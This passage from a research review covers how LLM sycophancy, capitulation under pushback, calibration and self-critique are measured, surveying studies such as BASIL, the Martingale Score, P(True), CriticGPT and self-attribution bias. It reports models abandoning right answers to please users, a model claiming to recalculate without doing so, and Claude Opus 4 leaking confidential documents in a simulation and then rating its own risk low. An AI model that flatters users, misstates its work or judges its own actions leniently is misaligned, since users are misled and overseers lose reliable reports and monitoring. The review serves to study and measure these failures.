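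Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that asking a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters to reconsider is roughly neutral, but that would hold only if about half its initial answers were wrong. The largest Qwen model changed 15.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 22.9% of its wrong ones. If it started with 800 right answers out of 1,000, it would lose 121 and gain 46, and its accuracy would fall from 80% to 72.5%.

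The repair rates are also uncertain, because some of the first answers counted as wrong may have been right. The test included only questions where a simple text match had marked the model's first answer as right, and the "wrong" answers are the ones a language-model judge later marked wrong. There were also only 120 to 224 such exchanges per model.

Replies to pushback are hard to mark because a model may commit to a wrong answer, withdraw its answer without giving another, or respond to the objection instead of the question. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends. Aamir and Bin Adil found that between 50% and 99% of apparent withdrawals were responses to the objection. For one model, counting withdrawals as flips reversed the finding on whether simple doubt or emotional appeals did more damage. Running the same model at lower numerical precision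 changed about one verdict in ten.

### Correction and capitulation

A model's reply to a challenge can help show whether it is correcting an error or giving in. Huang and Zhang gave six models arithmetic problems in which a short program repeatedly updated two numbers. Under most of the polite objections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new working in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% when there was no objection, and 85% to 94% of the replies with working reached the right conclusion. Sonnet abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones.

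Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without recalculating. When the user stated an opposing opinion, the model changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no working, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one case, it said it was recalculating but showed no calculation and gave a new wrong value. A changed answer is therefore more trustworthy when the model shows new working, though a tester still has to check that the working is sound.

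*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines the written reasoning of models that answer correctly at first but later give in. It counts how often the reasoning still reaches the right answer when the stated answer first becomes wrong. A mismatch between the reasoning and the stated answer can be detected without labels, but confirming that the reasoning is right requires the answer key.

Even a highly capable model can abandon a right answer when simply challenged. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 switched to a wrong answer in 4 of 20 sampled cases where it had been right and was then asked "Are you sure?" Models that accepted corrections more readily did so in none of theirs. These results show that the problem can occur, but 20 cases per model are too few to estimate its frequency reliably.

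### When changing an answer is rational

A user may know something the model does not. If someone who lives in a small town says the model has named the wrong mayor, the model should become less confident even if the user offers no proof. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to give up right answers when the user adds no information can make it worse at correcting wrong answers when the user supplies evidence. A test that rewards a model for never changing its answer would discourage such corrections.

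Bayes' rule shows how far an opinion should move a belief if its source has a known accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% sure of option A on a two-option question, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses B. The model's confidence in A should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

It should become less sure but keep its answer. With a 90% accurate adviser, its confidence would fall to 31% and it should switch.

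In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two options for a city's latitude, then told them a fictitious second model's answer and accuracy. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. In half of the conditions, they also hid the model's first answer from it, which can't be done with a person.

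When the first answer was hidden from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, opposing advice reduced its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule required. In the example above, an overreaction of that size would take confidence from 80% to 37% instead of 63%, so the model would switch when it should not. Supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect. Gemma also reacted to an adviser that was 50% accurate, whose advice on a two-option question is worthless. When that adviser disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77%.

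Showing Gemma its own first answer had the opposite effect, reducing how often it followed opposing advice from 85% to 39%. A paired-prompt test and a cross-turn test can therefore give very different flip rates for the same model and the same opinion. A low cross-turn rate may partly reflect a tendency to keep the earlier answer, whether or not it is correct.

Other models' opinions can also have too much influence. The 2026 study *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* compared unanimous groups of other models with divided ones. Unanimous wrong groups increased changes from right to wrong answers much more than unanimous right groups increased changes from wrong to right.

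### Separating sycophancy from evidence with BASIL

A real user doesn't come with a stated accuracy, so it is hard to say how far the user's opinion should move the model. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, approach this problem without labels. They ask for the probability of an outcome X, given some evidence E, in three versions:

- **Neutral:** the prompt contains the evidence and nobody's opinion.
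- **Third party:** it adds that a named person believes X will happen.
- **User:** it says "I believe" instead.

The difference between the last two versions isolates the effect of attributing the opinion to the user. Atwell and colleagues measure this effect as a change in log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which gives more weight to changes in p near 0% and 100%.

They also ask the model for its prior, P(X), and for the probability of the evidence if X is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should have stated after seeing the evidence:

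P*(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

In an invented example, X is that a buyer and a seller will agree on a price, and E is that the seller offers free delivery. The model gives X a prior of 40%. It says that such an offer has a 60% chance if the two are going to agree and a 30% chance if they are not. Bayes' rule gives 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. The model's stated probabilities are:

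| Version | Stated probability | Log odds | Distance from 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 0.41 | 3 points |
| Third party: "Maria believes they will agree" | 65% | 0.62 | 8 points |
| User: "I believe they will agree" | 80% | 1.39 | 23 points |

Maria's opinion adds 0.21 to the log odds. Replacing Maria with the user adds another 0.77, which BASIL counts as sycophancy.

Atwell and colleagues applied the method to predictions of how conversations would end, moral judgements, and judgements of what is acceptable in different countries. When they asked each model directly for a probability, attributing the opinion to the user increased the log odds by between 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. These shifts would raise a probability of 50% to about 52% and 76%, respectively.

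GPT-4o mini's log odds rose by 0.40 between the neutral and user versions, but 0.32 of this rise had already appeared with the third party's opinion. Someone using a simple paired-prompt test would have attributed the whole rise to the user. The third-party control is imperfect because users often know more about their own negotiations than an unknown Maria does, so a careful reader might reasonably give their opinions more weight.

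The comparison with Bayes' rule is harder to interpret. The models' neutral answers were already typically 20 to 45 percentage points away from the values Bayes' rule gives for their own numbers. If a model reacts too weakly to the evidence, pressure from the user may push it closer to the Bayesian answer by accident. In the example, a move from a neutral answer of 45% to a user-influenced 58% would look like an improvement. Across all cases, the user's opinion increased the error of some models and reduced that of others.

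Atwell and colleagues also found that the error grew when a model that had already overreacted to the evidence moved further towards the user. This is true by definition, because the second move is in the same direction as the first. Their Bayesian target also accounts only for E, so even a justified response to the user's opinion counts as an error.

Two training methods based on this target reduced the Bayesian error of Llama 3.2 1B, the only model they were tested on. BayesSFT selects 600 answers that were already close to the Bayesian values and trains the model to give the same answers in all three versions. BayesDPO trains the model to prefer whichever of two candidate probabilities is closer to the Bayesian value.

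BayesSFT cut the user-specific shift from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift caused by a third party rose from about zero to 0.66. The model's answers mostly no longer depended on whether an opinion came from the user, but they had started to follow other people's opinions. BayesDPO reduced the user-specific shift less, to 0.41. When Atwell and colleagues took five samples per question instead of one direct answer, BayesDPO still reduced the total shift between the neutral and user versions, while BayesSFT increased it.

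### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

A model can also respond too little to new considerations. The Martingale Score (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for this fault in a model's reasoning. It relies on the principle that a Bayesian forecaster should not be able to predict the direction in which their own forecast will change next. If they expect further thought to raise it from 70% to 80%, they should raise it now.

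He and colleagues record a model's belief early in its reasoning and again later, and then fit a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = β₁ × initial belief + β₀ + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. Bayesian updating predicts a score of zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. In a made-up example, a model starts at 20%, 50% and 80% on three questions and ends at 15%, 50% and 85%. The changes are −5, 0 and +5 points, and the slope is 0.17.

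They tested six models on forecasts, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. GPT-4o estimated the belief expressed in each reasoning step. When the models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject. It averaged 0.04 per step for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

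Random mistakes by GPT-4o can't easily explain the positive scores. If it rated an initial belief too high by chance, the next rating would tend to be lower, which would push the slope below zero. But a positive score doesn't prove that the reasoning made the answers worse. A model whose first forecasts are too cautious could improve them by moving each one further from 50% and still get a positive score.

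He and colleagues checked the score against outcomes. Forecasting set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. For models reasoning alone, a score of zero corresponded to forecasts slightly better than always saying 50%, and a score of 0.04 to slightly worse ones. They acknowledge that they did not show this link for the paper decisions, perhaps because acceptance is itself a noisy standard. As with the forecasting rules, the comparison is between whole set-ups, not individual answers. It also covers only the models' own reasoning, not how they respond to outside evidence.

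### Anchoring a model's own view

For everyday advice, a tester may have no outcome to check and no likelihoods to put into Bayes' rule. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead compare a model's answers with its own usual view. They wrote 600 topics with two defensible sides, such as decisions about diet, money and relationships, and asked each model 30 times whether each choice was good or bad. If at least 80% of the answers agreed, they treated that view as the model's anchor. They then started new conversations in which the user expressed the opposite preference, and sampled another 30 answers.

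This produced 290,460 responses from 17 models. The share that reversed the anchor ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B. Models that scored higher on a public ranking of chatbots tended to reverse less. Reversals were most common on education (39%) and least common on the environment (7%).

A reversal isn't necessarily sycophantic. An anchor can have 80% agreement, in which case about 20% of new answers would contradict it without any influence from the user. Jiang and colleagues don't subtract this background rate. Preferences can also matter, since whether a course of study is good for someone depends partly on whether they want to do it. Reversals were more common on personal topics than on widely shared norms.

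Jiang and colleagues then tested whether a detector could recognise a reversal from the response alone, without the user's message or the model's anchor. They had told the models not to mention the user's preference, so the detector could not rely on phrases such as "your preference is valid". The best detector, RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on labelled responses, had an average AUROC of 0.70. It reached 0.88 on Mistral models but only 0.65 on GPT and 0.60 on Gemini. Two general-purpose language models given instructions but no training examples scored 0.59 and 0.54.

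Detectors also worked less well on unfamiliar models. Those trained on one family of models had an average AUROC of 0.67 on that family and 0.60 on others. Training on nine open models together worked better, reaching 0.78 to 0.79 on GPT models in a separate test. Even then, it is unclear whether the detectors had learned to recognise sycophancy or just unusual opinions. Most models probably agree that cleaning up after pets is good, for example, so a response that calls it bad is suspicious whatever the user said. A detector that relies on unusual opinions would flag an honest but unusual response and miss a sycophantic one that supported a popular view.

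### Sycophancy that causes no reversal

All these tests check whether the model changes its answer, so they can miss sycophancy that is present from the start. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, give the example of a team leader who says that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the model accepts this in its first reply because a team leader should know best, it has no independent answer to abandon later, and a test that compares turns would record a stable answer. Comparing that reply with the model's reply to a neutral version of the question could expose the problem, but only if the tester knows which parts of the user's message to remove.

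A model can also stick to a wrong answer under pressure. In the GPT-4o figures above, 121 of 153 wrong answers passed in this way. Written reasoning may make this worse. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a worked calculation containing one deliberate mistake and presented it as the model's own earlier answer. When the user disputed the result, Sonnet was less likely to abandon the wrong answer than when it had seen only the wrong value. It still corrected the error in 57% of its replies to one kind of dispute and 38% of its replies to another.

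A model can flatter a user without changing its verdict. In the team leader's case, it could correctly say that nothing proves the colleague acted on purpose and still call the complaint a sign of exceptional leadership. This would pass a test based on flip rate, and Jiang and colleagues explicitly exclude excessive praise from their study. Pulipaka and colleagues have a language model read whole conversations and apply ten rules, including one that praise and blame should match the evidence. They score warmth separately, so that a model can acknowledge the user's frustration without losing marks for sycophancy. The eight models they tested tended either to give in under sustained pressure or to become cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first.

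The neutral question may itself produce a sycophantic answer, in which case adding the user's opinion changes nothing. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) measures this separately from sensitivity to pressure. It uses eight versions of each situation, including a neutral one and others that seek reassurance, express distress or ask for independent judgement. Its sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions in which only one reply is sycophantic. If four of the eight replies are sycophantic, 16 of the 28 pairs differ and the score is 0.57. If all eight are sycophantic, the score is zero, just as it is if none are.

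On open-ended requests for advice, several of the nine open models affirmed the user in nearly every version, so their replies were both stable and sycophantic. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had a similar problem, since it tended to validate users even without an explicit challenge. To detect this sycophancy, Huang and colleagues needed a standard from outside the model. They used the verdicts of an online community for moral disputes and a GPT-4-based judge for open-ended advice. The judge's labels matched human ones on 86% of 500 responses.

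## Asking a model to criticise its own work

A tester can ask a model to rate its confidence in an answer, judge a finished answer true or false, find the flaw in it, or revise it. This is simpler than pushing back on the answer and inferring from the model's reaction whether something was wrong. Each request produces different evidence. A rating is a number that a program can compare across thousands of answers, and a critique is a specific claim that somebody can check. A revision is only another answer, which may also be wrong.

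### Detecting, locating and repairing

To correct a mistake deliberately, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty part and fix it. Studies that score only the revised answer can't measure these abilities separately. A model may solve the problem again and fix an error it never noticed. It may also notice an error and be unable to fix it.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured error detection and repair separately on 500 school maths problems, using three older models. Each model classified its own wrong solutions as correct or incorrect and, in another test, tried to fix them.

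| Model | Wrong solutions | Share the model called wrong | Share the model fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% |

Claude 3 Haiku detected far fewer errors than GPT-3.5 but fixed about as many, so a tester could not have predicted one ability from the other. The detection rates are hard to interpret on their own because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution wrong would score 100%.

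Li also concludes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. The evidence for this is weak because DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models, made only 30 errors. Its true repair rate could plausibly be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates.

In a further test, each model first guessed which step was wrong and then used that guess as a hint. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 27% to 15% and Claude's from 29% to 13%, while DeepSeek fixed eight errors instead of five. Models in the earlier work could repair errors once somebody showed them the correct location, but a wrong guess may direct a model to a step that contains no error.

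### P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known way to ask a model for a verdict on an answer. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, such as "George Washington" for the first president of the United States, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. The tester reads it from the model's token probabilities, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence in words.

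The researchers tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school maths, word prediction and programming. When the largest model gave one of its own answers a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its average answer. This advantage grew with model size.

Without worked examples in the prompt, most P(True) values were close to 50% and matched the real success rates poorly. Adding examples mainly brought the values closer to those rates. It did less to improve the AUROC, which measures how well the values separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

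For models of every size, answers from smaller models were easier to judge. One likely reason is that a model is less likely to give an answer it can easily recognise as wrong, so the mistakes that remain in its own work are the ones it is most likely to accept as correct.

Models judged their answers to short questions better when they were shown five of their own sampled answers before being asked whether one of them was correct. The improvement was smaller for long solutions and code. This method combines self-critique with repeated sampling, so it probably still misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

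Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on school maths. Adding arithmetic, word prediction and programming to the training data raised its AUROC on maths to 0.75. Like other detectors trained on labelled answers, it works best on questions similar to its training questions.

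### Critiques and the flaws they leave out

A written critique gives a reviewer a specific claim to check, which a verdict of "false" does not. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to write critiques of summaries. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the setting was a video game.

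To test whether such critiques help people find flaws, the researchers asked workers to write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and to record what the flaw was. Other workers found the recorded flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques from the model.

The extra criticisms were almost as reliable. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when workers had help and 73% when they did not. On summaries written by the model, workers with help found something to criticise in 78% of cases, and workers without help in 54%. Reviewers without help therefore often missed something in the summaries they passed, although some of the additional criticisms were minor.

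Saunders and colleagues then asked whether models leave out flaws that they can detect. They compared three ways of choosing an answer:

1. Take a single answer from the model.
2. Take two answers and keep the one that the model's own yes-or-no judgement rates as less likely to be flawed.
3. Take two answers, have the model criticise both, and keep the one with the less serious valid criticism, as judged by a person or an exact checking program.

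If the second method gives better answers than the third, the model's judgement contains information missing from its critiques. This was true for summaries, where the difference did not shrink in larger models, and for a logic puzzle in which the model has to find values that satisfy a set of conditions. For addition and reading comprehension, critiques worked better than the yes-or-no judgement.

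The result for summaries could mean that the model was aware of specific flaws and failed to mention them. It may instead have recognised a careless worker's writing style and judged the summary likely to be flawed without finding anything wrong. Either way, an empty or trivial critique is weak evidence that an answer is sound, so a tester should also look at the model's verdict.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, also relies heavily on planted errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT attaches its comments to quoted pieces of code. Longer critiques were more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints.

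Catch rates on planted bugs may overstate how well a model finds bugs in its own code. A planted bug may stand out because the model did not make that mistake, whereas a natural bug is one the model treated as correct when it wrote the code.

### The dispute over self-correction

Early studies reported that models could improve their answers by criticising them. Jie Huang and colleagues challenged this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024). Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, summarises this line of work as showing that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and often do worse after reconsidering. A 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction works mainly when reliable outside feedback is available, and that producing feedback is the hard part.

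An experiment on self-correction can give the model feedback from the answer key without making this obvious. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. When asked to revise, it fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. If the experimenter uses the answer key to decide which answers to send back, the model revises only the 300 wrong ones, and the score rises to 760. A user without the key would have to send back all 1,000. The model would then fix 60 answers and spoil 70, and the score would fall to 690.

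In Li's study, Claude 3 Haiku fixed 61% of its wrong solutions in up to three rounds of checking and solving again, although it had recognised only 10% of them as wrong. Only wrong solutions went through these rounds, so the study doesn't show how many correct ones the same process would have spoiled.

A model can improve its answers by reviewing them without an answer key. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge its answers and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the gain.

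*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a model repeatedly judges its own solution. If it finds a fault, it locates the faulty thought, returns to that point and tries again. It stops once it accepts the solution. Its verdicts were 70% to 87% accurate across rounds, and overall the system corrected more answers than it made wrong.

In later rounds, the model flagged more of the wrong solutions but recognised fewer of the right ones. Some of this decline follows from the design, because the right solutions that were easy to recognise have already left the loop. Those that remain are ones the model has misjudged at least once or has only just repaired. A user should therefore trust a flag from the third round less than one from the first.

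### Confidence at the moment of error

Many systems ask a model to rate its confidence after every step, so that a program can stop it when the rating drops. Theron tested whether the rating does drop. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at maths problems. After each step, they rated their confidence in that step and in everything so far. The analysis covered problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the attempts at these problems with reference solutions and found the first mistake in 2,017 of them.

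At the step with the first mistake, the models' average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Llama's confidence in its work so far dropped by ten points or more at only 9% of its errors, and at 4% of comparable sound steps. For the other three models, confidence dropped that much at fewer than 2% of errors. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence in the work so far had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

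Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the faulty step with either 95% or 10% and let the models continue. Theron also made the same change at sound steps in correct solutions, to measure how much doubt harms correct reasoning.

| Model | Confidence in the faulty step | Errors fixed with 95% inserted | Errors fixed with 10% inserted | Sound solutions kept with 95% inserted | Sound solutions kept with 10% inserted |
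|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.3% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.3% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Inserting doubt helped all four models recover from errors, even though the number did not explain what was wrong. It also made all four abandon sound reasoning more often. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the doubt is justified. Let g be the gain in percentage points on faulty steps, and c the loss on sound ones. Inserting doubt raises accuracy on average only if the share of flagged steps that are really faulty is above

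c / (g + c)

For Llama, g is 10.2 and c is 13.0, so at least 56% of the flags must be right. The threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. These figures assume one flag per solution. A monitor that checks every step has more chances to interrupt sound work. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it will interrupt 23% of solutions within their first five sound steps.

The models' own ratings do not produce flags nearly this good. But these are small models without special training in long reasoning, and they rated each step while still working on the problem. Theron did not test whether they would notice more mistakes when reviewing the same steps in a new conversation.

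### Error signals inside the model

A model may contain information about its errors that its stated confidence does not express. Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment allows a comparison of the two. When Gemma judged its own answers, it confirmed 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 questions, these rates imply:

| | Gemma calls it wrong | Gemma calls it right | Total |
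|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 15 | 740 | 755 |
| Wrong answers | 78 | 167 | 245 |
| Total | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

About 84% of Gemma's objections are justified, so they deserve attention. Its approval is much less informative, since 18% of the answers it approves are wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers. As an error detector, the yes-or-no verdict has an AUROC of 0.65. The confidence Gemma had stated earlier did better, at 0.74, because a number can express mild doubt. Testers may therefore get better results by asking for a rating and choosing a threshold than by asking for a verdict.

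The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on Gemma's internal activations just after its answer. The probe predicted whether Gemma would call the answer right or wrong with an AUROC of 0.99. Their best prediction from Gemma's stated confidence, its token probabilities and whether the answer was correct reached 0.91. Much of the information behind the verdict was therefore present before Gemma processed the request to verify.

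Predicting Gemma's verdict is easier than predicting whether the answer is right, but a probe that reproduced the verdict perfectly would approve two-thirds of the errors, as Gemma does. A separate test examined whether the activations could show which wrong answers Gemma was able to fix. Among the wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe identified the successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.61, while the behavioural signals did no better than chance. This suggests that Gemma's activations contain a weak signal of which errors it can fix, and that this signal is missing from its output.

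Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, trained a larger detector, Gnosis, to predict correctness directly. Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters to an existing model and leaves that model unchanged. It takes as input the model's final-layer activations for the whole answer and its attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It compresses both to a fixed size and returns the probability that the answer is correct.

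On competition maths, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 0.79 for a standard measure of uncertainty in the model's token probabilities. On trivia, it reached 0.87 against 0.64, and on academic questions 0.80 against 0.73. It often matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model used as a judge, but for maths answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini reached 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85.

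These results are compatible with the flat ratings Theron found. Gnosis uses the internal record of a complete answer and was trained on many answers to recognise mistakes, while Theron's models had to turn any doubt into a percentage as they worked. But the two studies used different models, so they don't show that Theron's models had internal signs of doubt that they didn't report.

Reading activations also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually lack, and a detector of correctness has to learn from answers already known to be right or wrong. Some errors may leave little trace in the activations. Tan and colleagues' classifier, which also read activations, was much less accurate on mistakes that the model repeated every time.

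### A model's own errors and everyone else's

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because nothing prompts it to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. When the user's message claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, a model replied that the answer was 2, but when the claim appeared at the start of the model's own reply, the model ended its turn without correcting it.

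The study measures the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when a mistake is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's mistakes and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, was 41%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the open models' average blind spot by 89%, so they had usually been capable of correcting the error.

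Tsui traces the problem partly to training data. In several common training sets for ordinary chat models, at least half of the examples contain no words such as "wait" or "hold on", which often introduce a correction. In two large sets of examples written by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 such words.

The two versions differ in more than the position of the error. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, but when the mistake is in its own reply, it continues that reply. The blind spot may therefore reflect a tendency to continue the existing text as much as a tendency to protect its own work. The tests with "Wait" also included only cases with an error, and Theron's results show that the same kind of prompt can make a model abandon correct work.

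The planted mistakes make the problem look easier to solve than it is. When Tsui showed models errors they had made naturally, but presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They probably missed some of the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge.

In one experiment in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote code to fix real software problems and rated how likely its code was to be correct. The projects' own tests then showed which fixes worked. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when GPT-5 saw its code in a new conversation, as part of the user's message, 0.92 when the user asked for a rating in the message after GPT-5 wrote the code, and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Ratings given in the same conversation were higher, and they rose more for failing code than for working code.

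The effect could be dangerous where a model decides whether an action is safe. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents. It occasionally rated the risk of such a leak 0 out of 10 when asked right after doing it, but 9 or 10 when asked in a new conversation. In another setting, comments hidden in the code led a model to write insecure software. The model was five times as likely to approve this software when it appeared as the model's own earlier work. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

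Telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation usually changed its scores by less than half a point out of 10. The bias depended mainly on whether the work appeared in the model's own turn, and it was strongest when the model had actually written it. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by other models may therefore miss the bias. Methods that train a model to confess its faults at the end of its own work use a similar format and may have the same weakness.

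This bias differs from self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of others. Khullar and colleagues cite studies that link self-preference to models recognising their own writing and preferring familiar text, and another that found models also favour the outputs of related models. Self-preference can be harmless, because a stronger model's answers may be better, but it causes the most trouble when the model is wrong. Opening a new conversation removes the influence of the model's own turn, but the text remains just as familiar.

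### Recent leading models

Evidence on the leading models of 2026 is limited. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?". The writers were 17, 28 and 45 years old, and the models had to match each answer to its writer and rate their confidence. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

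Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time, with 64% confidence, and Grok 4.5 was right 35% of the time, with 73% confidence. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate, at 23%, and the most confident, at 88%. Five of the six models were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and sometimes they were less confident.

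After being given the true ages, one model cited its own stereotypes as a cause of error in 68 of 114 explanations. This model also had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. A model can thus explain a mistake convincingly once told of it, even if it showed no sign of detecting it beforehand.

Lee describes this as a case study, and it supports only narrow conclusions. It used just three texts, selected because the 17-year-old wrote formally and the 45-year-old casually. A misleading text will produce the same confident error repeatedly, so these results can't show how well the models rate their confidence on ordinary questions.

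### Missed errors and invented ones

Self-critique does not flag an error when the critique relies on the same false information as the answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, notes that self-correction gets worse when the source of the criticism has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer, and that a model's internal feedback cannot identify information the model never had. If a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, it will only confirm that date when it rereads its answer. A different model could catch the mistake, but only if it has not learned the same wrong date.

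A model asked "What is wrong with this answer?" can also report a flaw that doesn't exist, because the question implies that there is one. Saunders and colleagues' models had to write a critique even if a summary was perfect, so the researchers used separate scores to decide whether an answer needed criticism and whether a critique was worth keeping. They warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a bad one. When Theron inserted doubt into sound reasoning and added an instruction to re-examine the work, 92% of Llama's continuations showed signs of backtracking.

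As with any detector, a larger share of the errors a model flags in its own work are false alarms when its real errors are rarer. Suppose 950 of a model's 1,000 conclusions are right, and its self-assessment is correct 90% of the time for both right and wrong conclusions. Automatically withdrawing every conclusion it flags would remove 95 right conclusions along with 45 wrong ones.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) makes a related philosophical argument against letting a model's self-assessment automatically overrule its conclusions. Such a rule changes the outcome only when the assessment disagrees with the conclusion, and a usually reliable assessment may be unreliable in those cases. The process that produced the conclusion may also have used information the assessment cannot access. For example, an AI agent might correctly find a security hole in a program and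 then accept a general warning that investigations like its own are usually flawed.

Agolli accepts that the agent may instead have overlooked a real mistake that its self-assessment caught. Both cases look like the same disagreement, so training the agent to remove it could make either its conclusions or its assessments worse. The paper recommends treating an objection as a reason to check the conclusion, qualify it or delay acting on it.

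### When checking is easier than producing

Supporters of self-critique reply that finding an answer is often harder than checking one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a logic puzzle, where finding values that satisfy every condition can take a long search, but a single violated condition proves a solution wrong. A critique that names the violated condition is useful even from an unreliable model, because anyone can verify it in seconds. Similarly, a critic can show that a list is not in alphabetical order by pointing to two neighbouring words in the wrong order.

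In a study by Saunders and colleagues, larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. Larger models could also use critiques to improve their summaries, while small ones could not. However, the critiques were not clearly worth the computation they took, because generating several revisions without critiques and keeping the one the model rated best worked about as well, and possibly better.

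Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Criticising a plan to address climate change, for example, may require answering difficult economic questions, which may require forecasts that nobody can verify. When a model checks a factual answer without a reference source, it has to rely on the same knowledge that produced the answer. It may still identify the answer as wrong, much as a person who has forgotten a name can reject a wrong suggestion. Gemma identified about a third of its wrong trivia answers as wrong.

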